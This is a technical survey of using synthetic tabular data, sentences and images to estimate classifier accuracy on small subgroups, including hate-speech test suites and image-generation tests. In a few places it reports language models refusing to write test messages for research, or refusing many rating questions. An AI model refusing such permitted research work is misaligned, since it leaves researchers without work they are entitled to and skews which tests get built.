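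A generator can also get a subgroup badly wrong with little effect on a measure for the whole dataset. If it reversed every label in a group that makes up 1% of the data and got everything else right, the divergence would still be below 0.01. In the Adult experiment, the three generators ranked in the same order by divergence as by error, which supports using such measures to choose between generators. But CTGAN, with an overall divergence of 0.03, had an error of 0.28 points for one group and 17.64 for another.

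### What the spread of several generators leaves out

To show how uncertain an estimate is, 3S-Testing can use a deep generative ensemble, a method introduced in *Synthetic data, real errors*. The tester trains K generators on the same data from different random starting points, produces a slice with each, and scores the classifier on every slice. If Âₖ is the accuracy on slice k, the final estimate and its variance are

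$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{A}_k, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat{A}_k-\hat{\mu})^2$$

and the interval runs from two standard deviations below the mean to two above it.

All K generators learn from one test set. Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, worked out what averaging over several synthetic datasets can and cannot remove. They studied the error of predictors trained on synthetic data, but the same reasoning gives the expected squared error of an accuracy estimate:

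$$E \approx \frac{w}{K} + r + b^2$$

Here w is the variance between generators trained on the same test set, r is the variance due to which people are in that test set, and b is the bias. For a single generator with a very large slice, w and r add up to the fitting variance v from the previous section. Using more generators reduces only the w term, and ten generators reduce it by 90%.

The spread of the K results estimates only w. In an extreme case from Räisä and Honkela, each generator returns the real rows it was trained on, so all K results would be identical and the interval would have no width. With 20 real rows and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate would still have a standard error of 9 percentage points.

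The interval can nevertheless be wide enough in practice, because it uses the spread of single results. The standard error of their mean would be smaller by a factor of √K. This extra width leaves some room for the errors that the spread doesn't measure. The interval is about right if

$$r + b^2 \le w\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

If the results from five generators have a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval extends 10 points on each side and can tolerate a shared error of about 4.5 points. The method does not ensure that the shared error stays below this limit.

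Van Breugel and colleagues tested the coverage over 20 random splits of the data. With five or ten generators, their intervals were narrower than those from the two baselines and contained the reference accuracy more often. Each split drew a new test set, so this check includes the variance r, which can't be measured from a single ensemble. The result is good evidence that the intervals were wide enough in many cases, but it is an average over five datasets. If the interval for one of the five race groups in the Adult data never contained the reference value, and every other interval did, the average would still be 96%. The group with the 17.64-point error may be such a case, since an interval based on its spread of about 0.3 points would miss by about 17 points.

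The baseline for real rows was also weak. It used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws rows from the slice and measures how much the accuracy varies. Like the textbook interval, the bootstrap interval has zero width when the classifier makes no errors, so the Wilson interval would have been a stronger baseline.

*Synthetic data, real errors* describes the ensemble as a crude approximation. It considers training each generator on a separate part of the real data, which would make the generators more independent but give each one less training data. With five generators and a subgroup of 21 members, each generator would train on about four of those members.

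Correcting the textbook interval by formula is also difficult. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023) found that standard intervals from CTGAN and TVAE data can drastically understate the uncertainty. A correction exists for simpler statistical generators, but it assumes that errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, and errors from these two deep generators shrank more slowly. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) proposes a way to reduce the problem, which it attributes partly to intervals that ignore how many real rows the generator learned from.

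### Too much data, or too little

Van Breugel and colleagues say their method is of little use when the subgroup already has many real rows, because a generator then adds work without adding accuracy. They showed this on a bank dataset of 500,000 rows, and suggest that a tester rely on the real rows once their estimated variation falls below a small threshold, for example 0.05. If that means a standard error of 5 points, a classifier with 80% accuracy reaches it with 64 rows. The threshold can hardly be a variance, although their notation implies it is, because four rows would then be enough.

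For subgroups with fewer than ten rows, the estimates in the experiment were still close to the reference, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. The method is therefore most promising for subgroups with a few dozen real members. Training time is a smaller obstacle. Training one generator took between 1.5 and 38 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and an ensemble of K generators takes K times as long.

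An earlier experiment showed that generated data can be least reliable for small groups. *Synthetic data, real errors* used CTGAN to produce training data from records of Covid-19 patients in Mexico. A classifier trained on one synthetic dataset did about as well overall as one trained on real data, but worse for most small groups. Averaging 20 classifiers, each trained on the output of a different generator, removed this disadvantage and beat the classifier trained on real data. A test based on one generator doesn't benefit from this averaging, and van Breugel and colleagues used only one generator at a time, except in the coverage experiment.

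*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a generator may fit one group worse than another. Approximation error arises when the generator is too simple for a group's pattern. For example, some generators let each column depend directly on only one other column, so they can't represent a group in which readmission depends on the combination of living alone and recent surgery. Estimation error arises when the group has few rows or varies a lot. Training a separate generator for each group can reduce approximation error, since each generator can have its own structure, but it increases estimation error, because each generator learns only from its own group's rows. With 20 rows in a group, the increase is likely to outweigh the reduction.

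### Simulated changes in the population

The same generator can estimate how a classifier would perform in a different population, for example an older one. The tester specifies a new distribution for one or more columns, draws values from it, and has the generator fill in the rest. This assumes that people with the same values in the chosen columns are otherwise alike in both populations. Van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers and a generator on American prostate cancer patients, then used known features of British patients to estimate accuracy in Britain. The estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the unadjusted American test data and 18.0 for American rows selected to match the British features. When they used only one known feature, the assumption failed and the estimate was poor.

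### Tests with newer generators

CTGAN dates from 2019, and newer generators often produce better tables. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) compared CTGAN and four other generators with one built on TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables that needs no further training on the tester's data. On a simulated dataset with a known structure, none of the five outperformed it in any paired comparison. *TabFORGE* (2026) presents another pretrained generator and a benchmark of 23 generators on 45 real datasets. The benchmark holds back 30% of each dataset from training and tuning to help detect overfitting. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review, describes diffusion models that direct generation towards parts of the data with few examples. One of these newer generators might well reduce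 the errors in the Adult experiment, but a better score for a whole table does not show that the generator is more accurate for a group that makes up 1% of it.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, tested subgroup estimates directly. They used a diffusion model to generate intensive-care records for 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, then estimated how well a classifier ranked the patients in each subgroup by risk. The generated records gave a closer estimate than small real samples in 72% to 84% of the subgroups, and reduced the error by up to half. This supports the general idea, but the conditions differed from those of 3S-Testing. The small real samples and the reference sample used to judge the estimates both came from the generator's training data.

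Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, address a different weakness, 3S-Testing's lack of a theoretical guarantee. They divide the data into regions, each centred on one real example, and compare the classifier's losses on real and generated examples within each region. With enough data, the true error is at least the error on generated examples minus the average difference in loss. Their method, OSYN, generates many candidate rows and keeps those that maximise this lower limit. In their experiments on simulated and tabular data, it estimated the error more accurately than existing methods. A lower limit on error can show that a classifier is too inaccurate to pass, but not that it is accurate enough. Measuring the differences in loss also requires real examples, and in a subgroup with 20 members each region would contain just one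 real example.

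## How are test sentences generated, and who checks their labels?

In a table, the tester can request a subgroup by setting a column such as age or sex, but a sentence has no such columns. A single word or the dialect may be the only sign of the group, and the label depends on the meaning of the whole sentence. Researchers have tried most ways of writing test sentences on one task, hate speech detection, in which a classifier labels a short message as hateful or non-hateful. A subgroup here usually means the messages about one group of people, such as disabled people, regardless of who wrote them.

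Real collections of such messages cover target groups very unevenly. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset of posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten least frequent for only 2.7%.

### Hand-written templates

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) avoided this imbalance in *HateCheck* by writing the test sentences themselves. They defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They listed 59 things a detector should be able to do, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, each with its own test, and dropped those where people disagree about the right label, such as humour.

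Eighteen of the tests consist of hateful sentences, including threats, insults phrased as questions and sentences with deliberate misspellings. The other eleven consist of non-hateful sentences that look similar, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants", or a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. Without the non-hateful sentences, a detector that flagged every message would get a perfect score.

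Most of the sentences come from templates such as "I hate GROUP", where GROUP is replaced with names for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The 460 templates produced 3,495 sentences, and another 406 were written individually.

Templates meet two of the conditions for a valid test. Each sentence mentions the requested group because the tester inserted the name, and it takes its label from the template, so the tester only has to label each template once. Every group also gets the same sentences apart from the name, so a gap in results between groups can't come from one group's messages being harder to classify. Röttger and colleagues still had five trained annotators check every sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them. The researchers removed the other 22 sentences and all others made from the same templates,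 which kept the groups balanced and left 3,728 sentences.

The first results are dated, but they show what the design can reveal. A BERT model trained on tweets correctly classified 35% of the template sentences about women, and 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups. Perspective, a commercial detector from Google, was about 80% accurate for every group, but it correctly classified only 4% of the negated sentences, such as "No GROUP deserves to die".

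Current language models do far better, though some still have a gap for women. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four of them in September 2026. All four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences. For the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, Wang and Song calculated the excess error of each group g:

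$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

Here e is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it contains the group's name and 0 otherwise, and T is the set of templates. Hateful and non-hateful templates are treated separately. On hateful sentences about women, the excess error was 8.3 percentage points for the model Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 missed about one in ten of these sentences, compared with an average of one or two in a hundred for the other groups.

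Wang and Song also asked each model for its reasons. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 missed the sentence about women, it described that sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but described the same wording about at least one other group as an attack on a protected group. HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt did not close the gap. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the error counts don't depend on them.

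The same experiment showed that a template's "known" label depends on how hate speech is defined. All four models failed on the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and most of these shared failures involved abuse of individuals. HateCheck labels such abuse non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group, while the models use a broader definition. A tester whose platform bans all personal abuse would have to relabel those sentences before using them.

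### What rewording a template can change

HateCheck's sentences average nine words, and each template has one fixed wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the wording matters. They wrote 43 variants of five published templates for toxicity detection, keeping much the same content. For example, they changed "NAME is a ADJECTIVE GROUP" to "NAME can be described as a ADJECTIVE GROUP". A small panel of language-processing experts reviewed the variants.

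The classifier was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they trained further on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Bias in missed toxicity was the sum, over all groups i, of the distance between the group's false negative rate and the overall rate:

$$\text{FNED} = \sum_i \left|\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_i\right|$$

Rewording raised this sum from 1.22 to 2.77 and lowered the corresponding sum for false positives from 7.69 to 5.78. In a separate test of gender bias in sentiment classifiers, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different verdict. Nine significant differences disappeared, three new ones appeared and one reversed direction.

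One of the five toxicity templates supplied 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences. Sentences from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than their number suggests. If each template yields m sentences, and the outcomes of two sentences from the same template have a correlation of ρ, then N sentences are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

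independent ones. Even if ρ is only 0.1, 72,000 sentences from one template are worth about ten. To learn how a classifier handles a kind of statement, a tester therefore needs more wordings, not more names to put in the blanks. Wang and Song take this into account by resampling whole templates, not single sentences, when they calculate confidence intervals.

When a language model is the classifier, rewording can also change how often it answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, tried four rewordings on two commercial models and reports that neither model was less biased under the original wording in particular. But when the researchers reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna refused 61% of questions about people's intelligence in one setting, up from 10%. A tester should decide beforehand whether a refusal counts as an error.

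### Sentences written by a language model

Ribeiro and colleagues note that templates still depend on the tester's creativity. A language model can supply more varied wording, but it may not write what the tester asked for. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new sentences for HateCheck's seven groups and 24 of its 29 tests, leaving out the five on misspellings.

In their prompt, they explained that the messages were for a research project, asked for varied styles and lengths, and described the test in a line or two, usually starting from HateCheck's definition. Where the results were poor, they rephrased the description or added a HateCheck sentence as an example, and for tests on slurs they listed the words. They refined the prompts using only messages about Black people, then used the same prompts for every group, requesting 40 messages for each combination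 of group and test.

To check the results, they used an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. For each test they wrote hypotheses that a suitable message should satisfy, and rules for combining the answers. Negated hate, for example, needs two steps:

1. The model checks the hypothesis that the message contains a negation.
2. A program removes the negating words, and the model checks whether the remaining text contains hate speech against the group.

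"No immigrant deserves to die" passes the filter because the words left after removing "No" are hateful. The filter rejected another sentence GPT-3.5 generated for this test, "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered", because it contains no negation.

The filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 messages, or 81%. The share was lowest for women, at 74%, and highest for Black people, at 91%, perhaps because the team had refined the prompts on that group. After uneven filtering, the groups no longer have matching sentences, as they would with templates, so a difference in a classifier's accuracy between two groups may partly reflect which messages the filter kept.

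For the human check, three crowd workers rated how hateful each of 951 messages was. These were all the messages about trans people and all those about no protected group, so the check did not cover the other six groups. The workers' verdict matched the intended label for 91.5% of the messages before filtering and 92.7% after. The workers agreed little on whether a message suited its test, so a doctoral student judged that separately and found that 83.3% of the messages did before filtering and 88.6% after.

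These percentages imply that the filter mostly threw away good messages. It rejected 207 of the 951, but only about 26 of those had the wrong label and about 74 didn't suit their test. That waste may be acceptable because new messages cost little. A greater problem is that about 7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. If a share w of the labels is wrong, and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, a classifier with true accuracy A will appear to have an accuracy of

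$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-w) + (1-A)w$$

The next table applies this formula with 7% wrong labels.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are really label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 23% |
| 95% | 89% | 59% |
| 99% | 92% | 88% |

Wrong labels would account for most of the apparent errors of a classifier as good as the models that Wang and Song tested, whereas most of a mediocre classifier's apparent errors are real. Label checking that was adequate for the detectors of 2024 can therefore be inadequate for current ones.

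Jin and colleagues used the new messages to test HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. HateBERT was less accurate on the generated messages than on HateCheck's in 10 of the 13 tests of hateful messages, by about 30 points in the worst cases. Label errors of 7% can't explain a gap that large. HateBERT had scored over 90% on most of the HateCheck tests for blunt insults and dehumanising statements, yet it missed many generated messages of the same kinds. The messages it missed often contained no slurs or swear words, such as one claiming that disabled people can never succeed.

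The reverse was true for non-hateful messages. Of the eleven non-hateful tests, HateBERT was less accurate on HateCheck's sentences in seven and less accurate on the generated ones in three. A tester who replaced the templates with generated messages would have found more missed hate but fewer false alarms.

### Generated sentences as a source of new templates

Jin and colleagues knew which kinds of sentence they wanted. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SynthEval*, instead used generated text to look for kinds that nobody had thought of, and had people turn the discoveries into tests. For toxicity detection they proceeded as follows:

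1. They gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, five words from an existing dataset and let it continue the text. They repeated this until they had 100,000 sentences, none with a label.
2. They had Llama 2 and the classifier under test each estimate how likely every sentence was to be toxic, and kept the 10,000 on which the two differed most.
3. People read these sentences, looked for recurring phrases and patterns, and wrote templates with a definite label for each.

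Llama 2's answers only determine which sentences people read. It was 83% accurate on a standard test set, so many of the disagreements must have been its own mistakes, and using its answers as labels would have produced a poor test. People assign the final labels, but they only have to make one decision per template. In the sentiment experiment, a single template produced 4,814 sentences.

The team found eight patterns that confused toxicity classifiers. A RoBERTa model correctly labelled only 9% of sentences like "This book is awful" as non-toxic. When a hateful sentence was followed by "That's wrong!" or a similar denial, the model correctly labelled the combined text as non-toxic only 11% of the time. DistilBERT, a smaller model, got 88% of these denials right but misclassified every sentence criticising a book. People selected each pattern because it caused errors, so these failure rates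 can't be read as error rates on ordinary messages.

The method can also miss some of a classifier's mistakes. If Llama 2 and the classifier make the same mistake, their labels agree, so people may never see the sentence. Some difficulties are also hard to express in a template. Zhao and colleagues couldn't turn irony or similes into tests, though they noticed that classifiers misread both.

### Expanding a test that already exists

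Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *TestAug*, started from existing CheckList-style tests and used the language model GPT-3 to write more sentences like those in each test. The prompt contained a description of the test and three of its sentences. Two of the researchers labelled samples of the output by hand. If too many sentences in a test were invalid, the team collected at least 100 valid and 100 invalid examples and trained a classifier to filter the rest. They then turned the new sentences into templates by blanking out words that also occurred in the original test.

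| Task | Original sentences | New sentences | Original templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 292 | 3,275 | 29 | 1,441 |
| Paraphrase detection | 124 | 6,427 | 17 | 1,307 |
| Inference between sentences | 150 | 4,976 | 50 | none attempted |

Yang and colleagues tested whether the larger tests exposed more faults by training classifiers further on sentences from either the old or the new suite, then counting the errors on held-out sentences from both. For a BERT paraphrase detector, the error rate fell from 36.0% to 6.2% with the old suite and to 0.5% with the new one. For a BERT sentiment classifier, it fell from 33.9% to 9.0% with the old suite and to 8.3% with the new one, but the difference between the suites was well within the variation between runs. In four of seven comparisons, the result was slightly better without the sentences from the new templates. The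 benefit came mainly from GPT-3's new wordings, as one would expect if a classifier that gets one sentence from a template wrong tends to get the others wrong too.

The team left out hate speech because GPT-3 refused to write it. Jin and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried Llama 2 in place of GPT-3.5. Refusals can therefore determine which generator a tester uses and which kinds of hateful message the test leaves out.

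### Languages with little data

English has many hate speech datasets, but a tester working in Tagalog or Thai may have very few real examples for any group. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) used templates and a language model to build *SEAHateCheck*, a set of tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose the protected groups using each country's laws as a guide. They added people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers in Thailand, groups that HateCheck does not cover.

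Language models translated 655 English templates, and native speakers corrected or replaced the translations. Three native speakers checked each of the 16,415 sentences made from the templates. The team then gave examples from the templates to SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, and had it write 19,802 more colloquial messages. They chose it over another model because it refused less often. Native speakers checked 400 of its messages, about 2%.

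On average, 72% of the checked messages met all the criteria, compared with 83% or 89% of the template sentences (the paper gives both figures). The 72% may be too high, because messages were supposed to match the intended test, and in Indonesian the average score for this was only 0.47 out of 1.

Ng and colleagues ran several language models as classifiers on the template sentences that passed the check and on all the generated messages. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for OpenAI's o3 and Ministral, a small open model.

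| Language | Generated messages meeting all criteria | o3, templates | o3, generated | Ministral, templates | Ministral, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 72% | 89.0 | 81.5 | 66.5 | 76.3 |
| Tagalog | 61% | 82.6 | 74.8 | 66.0 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 75% | 80.2 | 77.2 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| Vietnamese | 80% | 87.6 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 81.6 |

Ng and colleagues attribute the lower scores on generated messages to weaknesses that the templates had hidden, but faulty messages could also lower the scores. o3's score fell most in Tagalog, where the fewest messages met the criteria, and least in Vietnamese, where the most did. Four languages are too few to establish whether faulty messages caused the drop. Label errors can't be the only difference between the generated messages and the templates, since Ministral's scores rose in three of the four languages. Testing the classifiers on only the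 generated messages that native speakers had approved would help to separate the two explanations, but 100 messages per language leaves few for any one group.

### Does the text resemble what a group receives?

Estimating how often a detector fails on messages about a group requires a representative mix of insults, subjects and styles, which templates lack by design. Jin and colleagues point out that hostility differs by group (immigrants are more often accused of crime, for example), whereas templates apply the same statements to every group.

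Generated text varies with the model that wrote it. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,838 messages about 34 groups, written by six language models and labeled by three people. Existing detectors generally performed well, but they did worse on text from newer versions of the models. Zhang and colleagues describe the GPT-4 messages in this collection as coherent but often formulaic, and those from an older model, OPT, as full of fragments and unfinished text. A detector's score for a group can therefore change with the generator even if the messages the group really receives stay the same.

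Zhang and colleagues also compared scores across datasets. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 score of 85.3% on the HateBench messages, 55.5% on a collection of real comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and 79.9% and 75.8% on two other sets of real posts. The real datasets differ from one another almost as much as from the generated one in labels, share of hateful messages and style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of generation. Still, these results give no reason to expect a classifier to score similarly on generated messages and on messages from a particular platform.

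Language models also tend to make the members of a group too much alike. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* calls this "flattening" and describes it as the most consistent failure of simulated survey respondents. The respondents' average answer may be right, but they give too few unusual answers. Test messages may not be flattened to the same degree as survey answers. If they are, the generated slice will contain many versions of the best-known stereotype about a group and few of the rarer insults that a detector is more likely to miss.

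One remedy is to vary the imagined writer. Zhang and colleagues collected 457,000 short descriptions of people, more than half of them inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. For variety, they selected 2,285 descriptions that were as different from each other as possible, then had eight language models write in the voices of the people described. The resulting messages were more varied than those from direct requests. However, this selection gives rare types of writer more weight than they have in the full collection. That suits the team's main purpose, training detectors, but it would distort an estimate of the error rate.

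The true proportions have to come from real data. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for example, uses representative, human-labelled datasets in several languages to evaluate GPT-5.1 and widely used detectors.

### Does it resemble what a group writes?

A detector can also harm a group by flagging what the group's members write. Members of some groups use slurs about themselves in a friendly or defiant way, and the early detectors misclassified most of these "reclaimed" uses. Wang and Song found that differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared when they compared identical templates. The differences had come from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

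Generators have difficulty writing messages that contain reclaimed slurs. When Jin and colleagues asked for messages with a reclaimed slur about trans people, the first of their published examples was "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. The label "non-hateful" is correct, but the message doesn't test how a classifier handles reclaimed slurs. Jin and colleagues suggest that people may have to write such messages.

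Wang and Song cite earlier findings that detectors too often flag African American Vernacular English, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. A tester can check for this with an invariance test that rewrites a sentence in the dialect. Multi-VALUE, a conversion tool, rewrites standard American English by rule, using grammatical features that linguists have documented in other varieties, such as leaving out "is" in "she is late".

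As with templates, the tester knows exactly what a rule changed, and the original label still applies as long as the change preserves the meaning. But grammar rules leave the topic and most of the vocabulary unchanged, so a speaker of the dialect might not write the resulting sentence. A change in the classifier's output shows that it is sensitive to grammar, but a classifier whose output stays the same may still misjudge real posts by speakers of the dialect, which also differ in words, spelling and topic. The Southeast Asian tests have a similar gap. People in the region often mix two languages in one message, but Ng and colleagues kept their template sentences mostly in one language and left mixed messages for later work.

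## How are images of a rare subgroup made?

An image, like a sentence, has no columns for specifying a subgroup, but a tester can describe the subgroup in a prompt to an image generator. The tester controls only the prompt's wording, so much of the picture is left to chance. Editing an existing picture keeps most of it unchanged. Rendering the image from a 3D model gives the tester control over every object, light and camera angle, but the result may look artificial.

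### Generating images from a prompt

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) introduced a procedure called PromptAttack in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They built it to search for failing subgroups, but a tester who has already chosen a subgroup can generate images in the same way. Their main experiment, on minivans, had four steps:

1. They listed the values of five attributes: 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds. These allow 18,720 combinations, and each combination is a subgroup.
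2. A program selected 1,230 combinations, so that every possible set of values for any three attributes appeared at least once.
3. They put each combination into a template, which gave prompts such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". Stable Diffusion 1.5 then made 16 images for each prompt.
4. They ran the classifier on the images and ranked the combinations by the median probability it gave to the label "minivan". A few badly drawn images have little effect on a median.

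Combinatorial testing, the selection method in the second step, avoided 93% of the combinations. Covering only every pair of values would take even fewer combinations, though still at least 195 here, because there are 13 × 15 pairs of colour and background. But some failures depend on more than two attributes. For example, one classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 small orange minivans seen from behind in a snowy forest as snowplows, but recognised the minivans when a single attribute changed.

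Naming the attributes in the prompt matters because a generator otherwise produces few images of rare combinations. Metzen and colleagues defined 100 subgroups of cars by colour, background and body type, and generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car." At least one subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named the attributes, every subgroup made up at least 0.5%, where an even split would give each 1%. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, assigned 89% of these images to the requested subgroup.

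To test whether the procedure detects real errors, the team planted some in a classifier that tells cars from trucks. They used CLIP to build 20 versions of the classifier, each of which tended to mistake one of the 100 subgroups, such as red SUVs in a forest, for trucks. PromptAttack then ranked all 100 subgroups from worst to best. The paper reports where the planted subgroup ranked, but not how many errors were recovered. With 16 or more images per subgroup, the rank was very close to the best possible. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two later versions, in whose images the car's colour leaked into the background.

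The benchmark was fairly easy. Each planted error depended on how well an image matched phrases such as "An image of a red car", and the prompts used almost the same words. A real fault may not follow a boundary that a prompt can describe so neatly. The team also chose its settings on this benchmark.

A classifier called VGG16 labelled 25% of the generated images of small orange minivans as snowplows, while a newer one, ConvNeXt, labelled only 1% that way. Since ConvNeXt recognised nearly all of them, poorly generated images can't explain VGG16's errors. Metzen and colleagues then found 16 real photographs of small orange minivans. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt six.

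The photographs confirm that the failure exists, but the generated images gave a poor estimate of its rate. ConvNeXt's error rate was 38% on the photographs but only 1% on the generated images, which would have led a tester to conclude that it had almost no problem. With only 16 photographs, the 95% Wilson interval is wide, from 18% to 61%, but still far above 1%. The team chose the photographs with CLIP and by hand, so they aren't a random sample of such minivans.

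Metzen and colleagues name three limits. If the generator fails to draw a minivan when asked for one, a correct classifier looks wrong, and only a person can reliably tell which of the two made the mistake. Some subgroups, such as images that share a geometric layout, are hard to describe in words. If the generator can't depict a marginalised group, the test can't reveal the classifier's errors on that group.

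Their examples show milder versions of these problems. The generator rendered "lightning" as good lighting, and it often left out the people requested for the background. In an experiment on pictures of people, one classifier scored up to a quarter of the images for some prompts as more like an ape than a human. One of those prompts described old African men with long hair. The misclassified images looked so similar that the team suspected the error affected a narrower subgroup than the prompt described.

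### Do newer generators solve the problem?

Newer generators make more attractive pictures, but these may be less useful for testing. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on images from 13 generators, then tested each classifier on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. Some of the results are below.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
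|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

A classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0% on the same photographs. The paper concludes that the classes are easier to tell apart in generated images. If so, a slice made with a recent generator could be an easier test than real images of the subgroup. The evidence is indirect, because these classifiers had learned patterns in one generator's images, and a classifier trained on photographs might be less accurate on the same images.

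*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) examined four recent generators: FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. A neural network could easily tell their images from real ones, even where people could not. The paper also shows that a classifier can do well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, which a tester with only synthetic images would not notice. However, among ordinary classifiers trained on synthetic images, those with higher error on synthetic images tended to have higher error on real ones. That would help a tester rank classifiers, but not estimate their error rates on real images.

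The gap between generated and real images matters less when the classifier is meant to recognise generated images. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tested five detectors of synthetic faces on generated images. It sorted 25 facial attributes into 12 groups and used two generators to make faces with every combination. These faces are examples of what the detectors have to catch, though the mix of attributes and generators may differ from the mix in actual use.

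### Changing one attribute of a picture

Changing one word of a prompt can change the picture in many ways. *BiasEdit* (2026), a paper on a method for making training images, found that images generated from prompts often differed from the originals in pose or camera angle, while edited images kept most of the original. Editing therefore suits the invariance tests described earlier, which need two versions of a picture that differ in only one respect.

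Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to classifiers that label faces as male or female, in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They edited generated faces instead of photographs, because each generated face has a numerical code that a tester can alter. Their generator, StyleGAN2, turns a code z into a face. They had people rate 5,000 such faces and fitted a linear model for each attribute j, such as hair length:

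$$s_j(z) = n_j \cdot z + b_j$$

Here sⱼ is the predicted rating and the vector nⱼ is the direction in which the attribute increases. Moving the code along nⱼ also changes any other attribute k whose direction nₖ is not at right angles to it. At first, shortening the hair made the faces look more masculine. The team therefore moved along an adjusted direction vⱼ, chosen so that

$$n_k \cdot v_j = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \neq j$$

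According to the linear models, only attribute j then changes.

They made 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, with every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each attribute of every face. They used these ratings as the labels, because a face generated to look female could look male. After they removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, 5,713 of the 8,000 images were left. The project took about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, roughly $6,200 in total, and the raters needed about ten hours.

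Two classifiers that the team had trained made the most errors on darker-skinned women when tested on real portraits of members of parliament, like those in the Gender Shades study. On the matched synthetic faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age had significant effects. The real portraits included almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair, so the effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin tone.

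Both results can be right, because error rates can differ between skin-tone groups even if skin tone doesn't cause the errors. Suppose a classifier misjudges 20% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair, whatever their skin tone. If 60% of women in one group and 20% in another have short hair, the error rates are 14% and 8%. A matched test would correctly find that skin tone has no effect, but the classifier would still misjudge women in the first group almost twice as often. To estimate those rates from edited faces, the tester would need to know how common short hair is in each group.

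### Attribute entanglement

An edit can change attributes that the tester wanted to keep, usually because they occurred together in the generator's training images. This is attribute entanglement. An edit that darkens the skin may also shorten the hair, age the face or alter the lighting, so a change in the classifier's score has no single cause. Roughly, the observed change D in the error rate is

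$$D = \tau + \sum_k q_k\gamma_k$$

where τ is the effect of the requested change, qₖ is the share of edits that also change attribute k, and γₖ is the effect of that extra change. Suppose the error rate rises by 6 points after an edit to skin tone. If the edit also shortened the hair in 40% of the faces, and short hair adds 15 points, the hair accounts for the whole rise.

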